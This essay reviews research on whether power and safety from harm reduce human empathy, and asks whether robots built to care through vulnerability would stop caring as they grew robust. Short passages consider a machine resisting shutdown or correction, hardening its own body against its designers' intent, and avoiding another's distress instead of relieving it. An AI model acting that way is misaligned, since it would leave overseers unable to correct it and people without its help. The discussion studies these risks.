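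FORRT's atlas of replications lists only one repeat of an experiment from the 2006 paper by Galinsky and colleagues, the email experiment. The atlas omits the conference report on the E task, so it may omit others. But the face-reading experiment seems never to have been closely repeated, and it was the only one in that paper to compare powerful people with a neutral group. The pooled evidence gives little reason to expect that power greatly reduces accuracy, since the early meta-analysis that Bombari and colleagues cite found that powerful people were very slightly more accurate (r = .07).

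The experiments with the opposite results need repeating just as much. No one seems to have closely repeated the 2009 experiments in which power improved people's judgments of others, or the experiment in which it did so only for people in a prosocial frame of mind. The same seems true of the 2014 experiment on motor resonance, though its result is less likely to hold up because Farmer and colleagues found no effect of power on automatic imitation.

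The most important gap in the replications is the 2008 study in which students listened to a stranger describe something painful, because it came closest to testing the old argument about pity. A better version would randomly assign listeners to control something the speaker wanted, to depend on the speaker for something, or to do neither. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between any two groups, it would need about 390 listeners in each, or nearly 1,200 in all, compared with 118 in the original.

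## 2009 to 2025: whether independence or safety from harm lowers concern

A prime minister controls budgets that millions of people depend on, needs almost none of them individually, travels in an armored car, rarely meets ordinary citizens and has little free time. If she cares less than a bus driver does about a stranger's bad news, any of these conditions could explain it. Most experiments on power changed several of them at once, so they can't show which one matters. A machine could meet some of these conditions without the others.

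| Part of power | An experiment that changes only this part | Would a capable machine have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control over others | Some people divide prizes among strangers and others only watch, all for the same pay | Yes, if people put it in charge of something |
| Independence from others | Some people need a stranger's cooperation to earn their pay and others earn it alone | Yes, if it can get its own electricity and repairs |
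| Safety from harm | Everyone expects a painful shock, a coin toss spares half of them, and all watch a stranger receive one | Yes, if backups and defenses make it hard to damage |
| Social distance | Some people chat with the stranger beforehand and others don't | Unclear |
| A busy mind | Some people have to remember a long number while the stranger talks | Probably less than a person would |

Of the explanations for why power lowers empathy, a busy mind is the least likely to apply to machines. In Fiske's account, an overworked boss overlooks people because human attention is limited, but a more capable machine could presumably keep track of more people. Social distance is harder to judge, because Magee and Smith treat closeness as a feeling that depends on needing someone, and a machine might have no such feeling to lose. A machine could certainly have control over others, but control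 might not affect it as it affects people. Kipnis's supervisors may have thought less of their workers because they credited the workers' output to their own threats and raises, and a machine need not reason that way. Independence and safety from harm are more worrying because they could remove what a homeostatic agent's concern depends on.

In the experiment on safety, people spared a shock by a coin toss will feel relieved as well as safe, and relief could make them kinder or less attentive. Researchers would therefore need another group whom the toss spares from something tedious but painless. They should also vary how bad the shock is, since Aristotle thought that terrified people pity nobody, and measure concern by what people sacrifice, such as how much of their fee they give up to spare the stranger. None of the experiments described so far used this design. Caspar's commanders, for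 example, all took a turn as the victim.

### Control over others and freedom from them

In 2009, Lammers, Stoker and Stapel tried to separate control (social power) from independence (personal power). They predicted that the two would have opposite effects on stereotyping, but that both would make people readier to act and pursue rewards. Their first experiment supported both predictions.

Stapel's fraud in other work is a reason to worry about the research he did with Lammers. Lammers says investigators cleared it, which is reassuring, but Lammers has an interest in the answer, and a replication by other researchers is better evidence.

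*Replication of Study 1 in “Differentiating Social and Personal Power”*, with 295 participants, again found less stereotyping among people with social power than among people with personal power, though the effects were considerably smaller than in the original. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so it isn't clear whether control over others reduced stereotyping or freedom from others increased it. Even if there were only three equal groups, of about 98 people each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest effect of independence.

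If the difference is real, independence seems to harm people's judgment of others more than control over others does. One plausible reason is that people in charge need to know about the individuals they deal with, as Overbeck and Park's professors did, while people who are merely independent do not. The title of a later paper, *Power corrupts, but control doesn't*, suggests the opposite, that power over others is harmful but control over one's own life is not.

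Stereotyping is also different from a lack of concern. Someone who thinks all old people are frail and confused is stereotyping them, but may be more willing to carry their shopping as a result. So although the replication is some evidence that control and independence have different effects, it doesn't show that independence makes people care less.

Van Kleef's 2008 study of listeners bears more directly on the question, because the powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know the person who was suffering. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Power and Compassion Mutually Exclusive?*, the researchers suggested that feeling less compassion and distress also reinforces people's power. If so, people who react coolly to others may later become independent of them, so their independence may not have caused the coolness.

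### Power as a painkiller

Power might also affect empathy by dulling pain. Luo and Schnall (2023), in *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, start from the claim that power lessens a person's own pain and ask whether it also lessens empathy for other people's pain. They report that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies, and that this "analgesic effect on empathy" depended on people's lasting traits.

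*The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*, a doctoral thesis also from Cambridge, describes how such studies work. In its first two studies, people looked at photographs of painful injections into someone's hand and then answered questions about how powerful they generally felt. Those who felt more powerful showed less empathy. These studies can't show that feeling powerful reduced empathy, so the next two randomly assigned people to play a powerful manager or a powerless subordinate before they saw the photographs. A later experiment used the recall prime, recorded brain waves and gave people a chance to help.

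The role-play studies are the most informative of these, but the thesis's abstract gives the direction of the results only for the first two studies. Neither that abstract nor Luo and Schnall's gives effect sizes or the sample size of each study, so the two abstracts are a weak basis for estimating how much power reduces empathy, if it does.

Even if powerful people do respond less, the reason may be something other than dulled pain. A "manager" might feel more distant from the person in the photograph, for example. To test whether dulled pain is the reason, researchers would have to measure people's own pain in both roles and see whether those who felt less of it also felt less for that person.

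Feeling less pain is also different from being safe. A boxer full of adrenaline may hardly feel a punch that breaks his jaw. People who played the manager were no less likely than the others to need an injection one day. Aristotle's argument is about what people expect to happen to them, not how much it would hurt.

### Placebo painkillers

Researchers at the University of Vienna have lowered people's pain directly, without involving power. They were testing the theory that people respond to another's pain partly through the same brain processes that produce their own. If that is right, a treatment that dulls pain should also dull empathy for pain.

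*Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation* (Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues, 2015) reports a brain-scanning experiment with 102 people. In this laboratory's usual procedure, a medical student posing as the study's doctor gives participants an inactive pill and calls it a powerful painkiller. The researchers then secretly weaken a few electric shocks so that the pill seems to work. Participants whose own pain the placebo had reduced also reported less empathy for another person's pain, and showed less activity in two brain areas that respond both to their own pain and to other people's. In a second experiment, with 50 people, naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids, also blocked these effects.

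The second experiment helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that people who believe they have taken a painkiller assume the shocks are mild for everyone, including themselves. Naltrexone should not change that assumption, unless it does so by making their own shocks hurt again.

But the effect on empathy has proved hard to reproduce. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) compared 45 people who took the placebo with 45 who did not. The placebo reduced people's own pain, but their ratings of another person's pain, and of how unpleasant it was to watch, were only 0.04 to 0.15 standard deviations lower, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 in earlier research with a very similar design. With groups this small, a true effect of about 0.5 would still fit the data, so the results don't strictly contradict the earlier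 research.

This experiment is more relevant to concern than the earlier ones because helping took physical effort. Participants believed that a stranger, who was really working for the researchers, would receive six very painful shocks. They could prevent between one and five of the shocks by squeezing a handle with 30 to 70 percent of their full strength. The placebo group helped less often when squeezing would prevent only one shock, but the groups did not differ reliably when it would prevent more. Once they had decided to help, the placebo group also squeezed very slightly less hard (0.43 against 0.44 on the study's measure of force), although the two groups tried about equally hard to win money for themselves.

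People on the placebo did fewer small favors but still worked to spare a stranger several shocks. This gives little support to the idea that people stop caring about others' pain when they feel less of their own, although the placebo only dulled their pain. However, Hartmann and colleagues replaced people who doubted the pill or didn't respond to it, and they couldn't screen the control group this way because it took no pill. The groups may have differed in how trusting or suggestible they were.

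Hartmann and colleagues also report that people for whom the placebo worked better found the stranger's pain less unpleasant and helped less as a result. But the researchers judged how well the placebo had worked by how low people rated their own pain. Someone who gives low ratings to everything would therefore look like someone whose placebo had dulled both their own pain and their response to the stranger's.

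In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) tested whether a placebo that dulls pain in one hand also lowers empathy for pain in the same hand of other people. They put a gel they called a strong local anesthetic on the right hands of 45 people and a gel they called inactive on the left. Shocks to the right hand then hurt less than shocks to the left (3.64 against 5.26 on a scale from 0 to 8). But when participants looked at pictures of everyday accidents to other people's hands, they rated accidents to right and left hands as about equally painful (5.42 against 5.38, after subtracting ratings for harmless pictures) and about equally unpleasant to watch.

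People in this study did find the pictures less unpleasant overall than 38 people who rated them online without any gel, and Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the placebo may have lowered empathy in general. But that comparison wasn't randomized. The online group was almost seven years older on average, and the people in the scanner had just spent about 45 minutes on another task with electric shocks. The result for particular hands is a weak objection to Aristotle, because having one numb hand gives a person no reason to feel safe.

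Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another. To try to remove the influence of expectations, they said each time that the pill would improve the brain scan. Naltrexone blocks the body's natural opioids, so it should have increased both pain and empathy. Instead, people rated their own shocks as less painful on naltrexone (d = −0.43) and found another person's shocks less unpleasant to witness (d = −0.36). Their ratings of how much the other person's shocks hurt did not change reliably (d = −0.21).

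People's own pain and their discomfort at someone else's both fell, as the theory of shared processes predicts. But the drug did the opposite of what the researchers expected, and it did not reliably change how long people could hold a hand in cold water, so it is hard to know what it did change. Braunstein and colleagues also note that all the placebo studies behind the theory come from their own laboratory and have yet to be independently replicated.

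### Paracetamol

Some evidence from other laboratories comes from studies of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). In 2016, Mischkowski and two colleagues reported two double-blind experiments in which 80 and 114 American students took either 1,000 milligrams of the drug or a placebo. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a part of the research in which students heard loud blasts of white noise. Those on paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant, thought another student would find it less unpleasant, and reported less distress and concern when they imagined that student hearing it.

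In the second experiment, unlike in most of the placebo studies, participants reported their concern directly. Across all measures, paracetamol lowered concern by about 0.45 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.76. But on the noise test, concern averaged 1.42 out of 5 with the drug and 1.68 without it, so neither group was very concerned about the student in headphones.

Duller pain also explains only part of the effect. Students who found the noise less unpleasant felt less concern for someone else who heard it, and this statistically accounted for the drug's effect on that test. It did not account for the drop in concern for people in short stories, or for a player whom others left out of a ball game. *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019) reported that paracetamol also made people feel less pleasure at others' good fortune, but the study reused the participants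 from the second 2016 experiment, so it was not an independent replication. If the drug weakens shared pleasure as well as pity, it may blunt feelings in general, and its effect on concern would then be weak evidence about vulnerability.

Vojcek, Robbins and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Acetaminophen on Cognitive and Emotional Pain Empathy*, gave 127 people the same dose or a sugar placebo and showed them pictures of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations. Empathy ratings were slightly but not significantly lower with the drug. When the researchers analyzed men and women separately, men on the drug saw less pain in the pictures than men on the placebo, while women showed no difference. With about 64 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.5 or more, so it could have missed the effect from 2016.

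There is little sign that painkillers lower concern for others in everyday life. Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues (2023), in *A pill as a quick solution*, surveyed 940 people, mainly young adults in Austria and Germany. How often they took painkillers was unrelated to how helpful they said they were or how much concern they said they felt for people in pain (both correlations −.01). People who thought of a pill as a quick solution reported slightly less concern (−.12) and helpfulness (−.16), but that attitude could reflect their personalities rather than the drugs. On average, participants took a painkiller only about once every two weeks. Those who took more presumably hurt more often, so the survey can't show how a life with less pain affects people.

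*Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments* (Xiao, Zhu and Luo, 2015) reports the effect described in its title. This fits the idea that people use their own pain to respond to others' pain. But a headache doesn't make someone easier to harm, so the finding isn't direct evidence that safety from harm lowers concern.

### Concern for people unlike oneself

All this research assumes that people feel for others by drawing on their own experience. Batson and colleagues questioned this in 2005. They compared similarity to oneself and nurturance, the inclination to look after someone who needs care, as possible sources of empathy for strangers. They found that only nurturance predicted empathy.

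Nurturance is a response to another person's vulnerability, and it doesn't seem to require being vulnerable oneself. Most adults who hear a hungry baby crying want somebody to feed it, though no adult expects to be a hungry baby again. This is a problem for the premise that people pity only what could happen to them, which implies that similarity should matter a lot, because a misfortune that strikes someone like me could easily strike me next. If much of human concern is like nurturance, people could become very safe and still feel concern for others.

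More recent evidence suggests that similarity does matter. Salles, Fadel and Mograbi (2024), in *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern*, found that people felt more concern for a sufferer who seemed moderately similar to them. The moderate-similarity group also showed less disgust than the low-similarity group, but the high-similarity group showed just as much, which the researchers take as a sign that they were distressed for themselves. Aristotle describes something like this in the same chapter of the *Rhetoric*, where King Amasis does not weep when he sees his son led to execution but weeps when he sees a friend begging. Aristotle's explanation is that the son's fate was too close to the king to be pitiable and was terrible instead.

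Salles and Batson could both be right if nurturance can produce concern on its own and similarity adds to it. Batson's result makes it plausible that safe people go on caring, but neither of them tested this by varying how safe the people feeling concern were.

### Being safe now and never having been vulnerable

People who take a placebo painkiller have felt pain all their lives and will feel it again within hours. At most, these experiments show what happens when pain temporarily fades in people who know it well. Someone who had never felt pain might be quite different.

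In their 2021 paper, Hartmann and colleagues cite research on people born unable to feel pain. These people still respond to pictures, videos and descriptions of others in pain, and the main brain areas involved are active in them as in anyone else. Apparently people can respond to someone else's pain without having felt pain themselves.

People who can't feel pain are easier to harm than most, because they may not notice a burn or a broken bone. They also know fear and grief, and they grew up among people who winced when they fell over. They are therefore evidence that someone can empathize with pain without being able to feel it, but they aren't evidence that concern can exist without vulnerability.

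Past suffering and present risk can come apart, as some ordinary cases show.

| | It could still happen to them | It can't happen to them |
|---|---|---|
| They have suffered it | Someone who keeps getting kidney stones | Someone who had measles as a child and is now immune |
| They have never suffered it | Someone healthy who has never had a kidney stone | A man whose wife is in labor |

A nurse who has had measles is immune to it but may remember what it was like. If pity depends on expecting to suffer the same misfortune, she should feel less for a child with measles than a nurse who could still catch it. If pity depends on remembering the misfortune, she should feel more than a colleague who was vaccinated and never had measles. Researchers could compare such people fairly easily, but they would have to account for the selfish reason a nurse who might catch measles also has for keeping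 away from the child.

The husband in the table looks like a counterexample to both accounts, since most men in his position are very concerned. Someone who agrees with Aristotle could reply that the husband has been in pain before and could be again, so "something like it" could happen to him. They could also reply that he might pity his wife because harm to her would also harm him. Such replies make the argument hard to refute with evidence about people. Everyone has been a helpless infant and can still fall ill and die, so experiments can only make people feel safer from particular harms for a time.

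A machine that starts out fragile, learns to care about people and later becomes robust would be a little like a nurse who has had measles and is now immune to it, but no human resembles a machine that nothing could ever harm.

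## 2019 to 2026: machines designed to care because they can be harmed

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) propose building machines that are deliberately fragile. They complain that researchers usually treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things have at least one goal of their own, which is to stay alive. They pursue it through homeostasis, keeping conditions such as body temperature within the range they can survive. In creatures with minds, Man and Damasio argue, feelings express how well this is going and guide what the creature does next. Machines that regulated themselves in a similar way might therefore "care about what they do or think".

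Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that a metal robot that people keep charged and repaired has no use for feelings of this kind. Man and Damasio would give it a soft body that can sense damage. They mention, for example, a stretchy skin that contains droplets of liquid metal and conducts electricity differently where it tears. Nerdist quotes them as saying they begin the design by "introducing vulnerability" instead of adding armor or computing power.

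In this proposal, vulnerability is a source of feeling and gives the machine a stake in its own condition, but a robot that cares about damage to itself need not care about harm to others. Man and Damasio seem to accept this. They think a robot with feelings would not be dangerous if it also had empathy, which they describe, in a passage that Science News quotes, as "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". Engineers would therefore have to add empathy separately for the robot to care about people.

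Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, went further in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argue that work on artificial empathy has focused on recognizing people's emotions and performing suitable responses, and that leaving out affect promotes sociopathic behavior. In the terms used here, such machines would have empathic accuracy without affect sharing. Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that AI has to be both vulnerable and fully empathic. Vulnerability presumably matters because a machine that can't be harmed has no capacity for distress that another's distress could trigger, and so can't learn from its own experience what harm is.

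The comparison with sociopaths is weak support for making machines vulnerable, though. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for the University of Southern California, points out that human sociopaths fear repercussions for themselves. They know they can be hurt, yet they feel little for other people. If they lack something a machine should have, it is a connection to others rather than vulnerability.

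*Machines with feeling analogues* (Damasio and Man, 2024) is a patent for a system with a soft housing, sensors and actuators. As Crable describes the general idea, programmers would choose internal variables to represent the machine's health. Undesired actions would upset these variables and good actions would steady them. But if the programmers decide which actions upset these variables, the machine has an ordinary system of rewards and penalties with a score labelled "health", and it isn't learning about harm from being fragile.

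### Vulnerability as a reason to cooperate

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive concern for others from vulnerability itself. They call an agent mortal if it could enter a terminal state, which is a state it can never leave. They define its vulnerability as the extent to which changes to its sensors, moving parts or decision-making make it more likely to enter such a state.

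Their argument also needs the idea of empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. Information theory measures it in bits. In the simplest case, an agent that can reliably bring about any of eight different outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A dead agent has none, because all its actions lead to the same state. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

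1. A mortal agent has to keep away from states it can't recover from.
2. Over a long and unpredictable life, the best way to do this is to keep many options open, which means having high empowerment.
3. Other agents can add to those options or take them away.
4. So the agent often protects its own options by helping others to keep theirs.
5. The agent may also come to treat others who are reliable and coordinate well with it as part of itself, and look after them accordingly.

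In these designs, the agent keeps helping because it can still be harmed and others affect how likely that harm is. This is closer to Rousseau's argument that people form attachments out of need than to his argument that kings lack pity because they feel safe.

Step 4 gives the agent a reason to help people who are useful to it. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention eldercare as one job for such machines, but a bedridden ninety-year-old may do little for a robot's future options. Step 5 is supposed to extend care further, and something like it may happen between people who live or work closely together. But a reliable wheelchair is easier to predict and coordinate with than a confused patient. People also sacrifice parts of themselves when it suits them, such as when they agree to have a gangrenous toe amputated.

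Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with a drive to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares some of our priorities. They offer no experiment on either point, but they cite simulations as evidence that vulnerable agents can come to care. The most relevant simulations are by Man and Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University.

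### How a homeostatic agent gets its reward

Yoshida and Man used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually changes its behavior to collect more reward. Keramati and Gutkin had proposed a homeostatic version in 2011. The agent has a drive, D, which measures how far its internal state is from a set level. Its reward is the amount by which the drive falls from one time step to the next:

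reward = β × (D before − D after)

β is a constant that sets the size of the rewards. In two of Yoshida and Man's tasks, the set level for energy was 0, the drive was the square of the agent's energy, and β was 100. A meal added 0.1 to the agent's energy, and in one of these tasks the agent used up 0.003 per step.

Suppose an agent's energy is −0.5, so its drive is 0.25. A meal raises its energy to −0.403 and lowers its drive to about 0.162, for a reward of about 8.8. If its energy had been −0.1, the same meal would have earned about 1.0. Food is worth more to a hungrier agent, and eating would leave an agent already at its set level slightly worse off.

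Surviving earns nothing in itself under this formula. Over a whole life the rewards add up to β times the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because everything in between cancels out. Starving to death is costly because the agent ends far from its set level. But if something else ends the life of a well-fed agent, the agent loses almost nothing. (Yoshida and Man also made later rewards count for less than earlier ones, which doesn't change this much.)

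### Feeding a partner

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) asked what would make one such agent feed another. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach.

In their simplest task, a helper and a partner each have either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low, and it stays there until it gets food. The helper decides whether to eat or pass food to the partner, which can't act. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

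The second task takes place on a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the partner trapped at the left. To feed the partner, the helper has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. In the third, both agents move freely around a field and either can feed the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and occasional accidents have the same effect, so an injured agent starves unless the other brings it food.

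Yoshida and Man trained agents under four conditions, 20 times each.

| Condition | Helper sees the partner's energy | Partner's need adds to the helper's drive | Helper learned to feed the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No |
| Affective | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A caretaker who can read the temperature in a tenant's flat is like the cognitive helper. A caretaker whose own flat goes cold whenever the tenant's does is like the affective one. In the affective and full conditions, the helper's drive was

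D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

so the partner's hunger disturbed the helper half as much as its own. The affective helpers could not see when the partner was hungry, so in the simplest task they passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. The full helpers were more selective and passed more food at the times when the partner's energy was low.

The cognitive helpers' failure to help shows that the training worked, not that knowing about another's need can never lead to helping. Yoshida and Man themselves show that in the simplest task, eating is always best for an agent rewarded only for its own energy. Seeing that the partner is hungry can't change this, because feeding the partner earns nothing. The partner's death does end the episode, but a well-fed helper loses almost nothing when that happens.

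The third task gave agents a selfish reason to help, since a partner they kept alive could later rescue them. Uncoupled agents still did not learn to help. This seems to be only weak evidence against step 4 of the embodiment argument, because the selfish reason was very weak. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1 percent of an immediate one. A fairer test would make accidents common enough that an agent would soon need its partner's help.

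### Whether vulnerability does any work

Yoshida and Man conclude that helping requires a coupling between agents, beyond each agent's regulation of itself. In their formula, a coupled helper's reward is its own usual reward plus half the reward that the partner would get for the same change. The second part doesn't depend on the helper's own energy, so an engineer could give it to a machine that never needed food.

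Yoshida and Man also define vulnerability as a vicious circle in which an agent in worse condition finds it harder to look after itself, and so gets worse. Only the third task includes this. In the first two, a hungry helper could fetch and eat food as easily as a full one until the episode ended, and coupled helpers fed their partners anyway. These simulations are therefore good evidence that a machine will help if its reward includes someone else's need, which is unsurprising, but little evidence that the machine has to be vulnerable.

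Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, tried to answer the objection that coupling is just a reward for the partner's welfare. Sanyal, an independent engineer, wrote a small controller by hand instead of training one. It chooses actions only by predicting its own internal state, which the partner's distress has already disturbed. When Sanyal cut this connection or supplied a false reading of the partner's energy, the controller stopped helping.

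This shows which part of the controller produces the helping. But a disturbance that only helping can relieve drives the controller to help in much the same way as a direct reward for helping would. Sanyal also acknowledges that, without coupling, information about the partner could not affect the controller's choices, so observation alone could not have produced help there.

### Learning to read a partner's need

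Vulnerability has a more plausible use in a follow-up experiment, which is the clearest case in which an agent learns to recognize another's needs from its own. In the first experiments, the software gave the helper its partner's true energy level. In the follow-up, reported in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) made the helper infer that level from the partner's outward expression, a set of five numbers that stood in for something like a face. A fixed rule, the same for both agents, turned each agent's energy into its expression. The helper learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to the partner's.

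The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the task with five positions. The ranges cover two versions of the experiment, in which the helper saw either the raw expression or the energy level it had inferred from that expression.

| Condition | Helper had learned to read expressions | Helper had not |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 342 to 356 | 295 to 368 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
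| Full | 2,625 to 2,812 | 1,125 to 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set level and never eats would die after about 333 steps, so the cognitive helpers evidently let their partners starve. Learning to read expressions seems to have made coupled helpers more effective, most clearly in the full condition. But even those that hadn't learned to read expressions kept their partners alive far longer than the cognitive helpers did. This surprised Yoshida and Man, who can't yet explain it.

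The method works because both agents express hunger the same way. A robot with a low battery doesn't wince or go quiet, so learning its own signs of trouble wouldn't tell it much about a person's. It could learn people's signs from people, as current AI systems do from text and images, but then it wouldn't need to be vulnerable to learn them.

### Needy and secure helpers

None of Yoshida and Man's conditions varied how needy or secure the helper was. Within each task, agents lost energy at a fixed rate, and the weight on the partner's drive was fixed at 0.5. The helpers were also fairly secure. In the task with five positions, a meal lasted about 33 steps, and the helper needed only 12 to fetch a meal for itself, carry another to the partner and return.

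The helper's energy did change from moment to moment, though, and a rough calculation for the simplest task shows how that affects helping. An agent's drive there is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, a difference of 2.95. If the partner's energy is low and the helper's is high, passing food relieves the partner, which is worth 2.95 times the coupling weight to the helper. It also leaves the helper with a 10 percent chance of becoming low, which raises its expected drive by 0.295. Looking only one step ahead, the helper should pass the food if the weight is above 0.1. If the helper is low too, passing the food means giving up its own relief of 2.95, so it should pass only if the weight is above 1. With the actual weight of 0.5, it should help when its energy is high and feed itself first when its energy is low.

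So these agents are less likely to help when they are in need themselves. Aristotle would have expected this of people who are ruined or panicking, but he would also have expected the completely secure to feel less pity, and the formula doesn't produce that effect.

Sanyal did vary how hard it was to maintain energy. In an 18-step version of the five-position task, the controller fetched food and passed it to a partner at the other end of a corridor. Helping lowered the controller's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raised the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. Sanyal then tried five coupling weights from 0 to 1 at three levels of metabolic load, meaning how quickly energy ran down and how much energy food restored. The controller helped at every weight of 0.25 or more when the load was low, but it never helped at medium or high load, even at a weight of 1.

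This is the only one of these studies to vary need, and its result agrees with the calculation. But changing the load changed the energy needed to move and the value of food as well as the controller's need, and there may not have been enough time for a rescue to bring a benefit. To isolate the effect of the helper's security, Sanyal would have to change how fast the helper alone loses energy, while keeping the partner's need and the energy required to help the same. That experiment would also be a first step toward finding out whether a machine would still care about others after becoming more capable.

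### How simple these agents are

The learning agents in these simulations are tiny by current standards. Their networks have layers of 16 units in the simplest task and 64 in the most complex, giving them roughly 2,000 to 34,000 adjustable numbers. Large language models often have hundreds of billions, around ten million times as many as the largest of these agents. Sanyal's controller doesn't learn. Agents in these worlds can be harmed only by running out of energy or, in the 2024 and 2025 tasks with a continuous energy scale, by eating far too much.

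Yoshida and Man's helper agents also could not escape their coupling, because the software added the partner's drive to their own at every step. People who are upset by someone's suffering can help, but they can also leave the room. A robot that read people's distress through a camera could similarly lower its own distress by pointing the camera at the wall, so its designers would need some way to make helping the easier option.

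## Whether such a machine would care less as it grew more capable

A machine that cares about people because it is vulnerable might stop caring once it became hard to harm. The old argument about kings, applied to machines, has three steps:

1. The machine's concern for people depends on its own vulnerability.
2. As the machine becomes more capable, it becomes less vulnerable.
3. So as it becomes more capable, its concern for people fades.

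The conclusion follows only if the first step means that concern keeps rising and falling with vulnerability. If the machine needs vulnerability only while it is learning to care, its concern could remain after the vulnerability is gone.

The second step is usually true, but a machine that runs a country's power stations may attract more attackers than one that mows lawns, and very capable machines could still harm one another. That wouldn't reassure people much, because a machine that had only other machines to fear might care only about them.

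Designers could also keep the machine fragile on purpose, as Man and Damasio propose to do with a soft body. But a homeostatic agent gets its reward by staying near its set levels, so it has a reason to store spare energy and to replace the soft body with a hard one, and a more capable agent would be better at both.

### Four ways to become harder to harm

Suppose a hospital robot runs on a battery, and people's distress affects it only by disturbing its own regulation. It could become less vulnerable in at least four ways, with different effects on its concern for patients.

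| Change | Example | Possible effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Shortages become rarer | It gets a bigger battery | It is seldom in need when it meets someone else in need |
| Each shortage does less harm | A flat battery pauses it instead of wiping its memory | A disturbance matters less to it |
| It depends less on people | It charges and repairs itself | It loses a selfish reason to keep people well |
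| Its needs become less like people's | Copies of it run elsewhere, so losing one body costs it little | Its own needs tell it less about theirs |

If the robot ran short less often, it could also become worse at noticing need. The helper that Yoshida and Man taught to recognize a partner's hunger had learned from its own hunger. A helper that never ran low would have no examples of its own to learn from, so it would have to guess what a hungry partner looked like.

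### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a patient's distress is 4 on some scale and disturbs the robot at half strength, a disturbance of 2. The robot's loss is its vulnerability, v, multiplied by the square of the disturbance, where v runs from 0 (nothing harms it) to 1 (very fragile). If it ignores the patient, its loss is 2² × v, or 4v. If helping removes the disturbance but brings a loss of 1, the robot helps only when 4v is more than 1, so v has to be above 0.25.

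The patient suffers just as much when v is 0.2 as when it is 0.3, but the robot helps only at 0.3. Someone who watched the robot become sturdier would see it help this patient every time until it suddenly stopped. The robot responds to any distress above 2 when v is 1, above 4 when v is 0.25, and only above 10 when v is 0.04. A tester should therefore watch whether it still helps with small troubles, because it would stop doing that first.

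Changing other parts of the example moves the point at which the robot stops.

| Case | The robot helps while |
|---|---|
| Starting case | v is above 0.25 |
| The robot already has a shortage of 1 | v is above 0.125 |
| The patient will later return a favor worth 0.5 | v is above 0.125 |
| Distress disturbs the robot at quarter strength | Never |
| Helping costs 0.3 instead of 1 | v is above 0.075 |
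| It gets a separate reward of 0.3 for each point of distress it relieves | Always |

In the second case, the patient's distress raises the total disturbance from 1 to 3 and the loss from v to 9v, so relieving it is worth 8v. A robot that never ran short would lose this extra reason to help, and one that needed no favors would lose the reason to help in the third case. Having needs unlike the patient's could matter most. If this halved the strength of the coupling, the loss would fall to a quarter, and even a completely fragile robot would gain nothing by giving up 1 to help.

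Greater capability can also reduce what the robot gives up by helping, which favors the patient. The robot helps as long as v divided by this sacrifice is above 0.25. It never stops helping if every upgrade halves both, but it stops after the fifth upgrade if each one halves v and cuts the sacrifice by only a third. Some sacrifices may grow, since a more capable machine could find better uses for the electricity that a hospital needs.

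Language-model agents, which have no vulnerability of this sort, help much less when they have fewer turns to finish their own work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that had their own tasks and could also do favors for another agent. They did favors 86 percent of the time with 15 turns per task and 43 percent with eight. With four turns they did none, although they still completed 98 percent of their own tasks. An explicit instruction to help when possible brought favors back to 87 percent, even with four turns, so a machine that stops helping has not necessarily changed what it values.

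The last row of the table matters most for the argument. The separate reward is worth 1.2 to the robot, which makes up for what it loses by helping, even when v is zero. Yoshida and Man's coupled agents get a similar kind of reward, and making them harder to starve would not weaken that reward.

The argument therefore doesn't apply to the agents that Yoshida and Man trained. It applies to designs in which another's distress matters only because it disrupts the machine's own regulation, and only if that disruption matters less as the machine becomes sturdier. Engineers can avoid the problem by adding a separate reward.

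### Concern learned while the machine was fragile

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns like a human brain, argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people keep a desire only as long as it keeps predicting reward, because the brain never stops learning. If so, a brainlike machine that learned to help while it was fragile would presumably unlearn the habit once helping no longer relieved anything, unless helping was rewarded separately.

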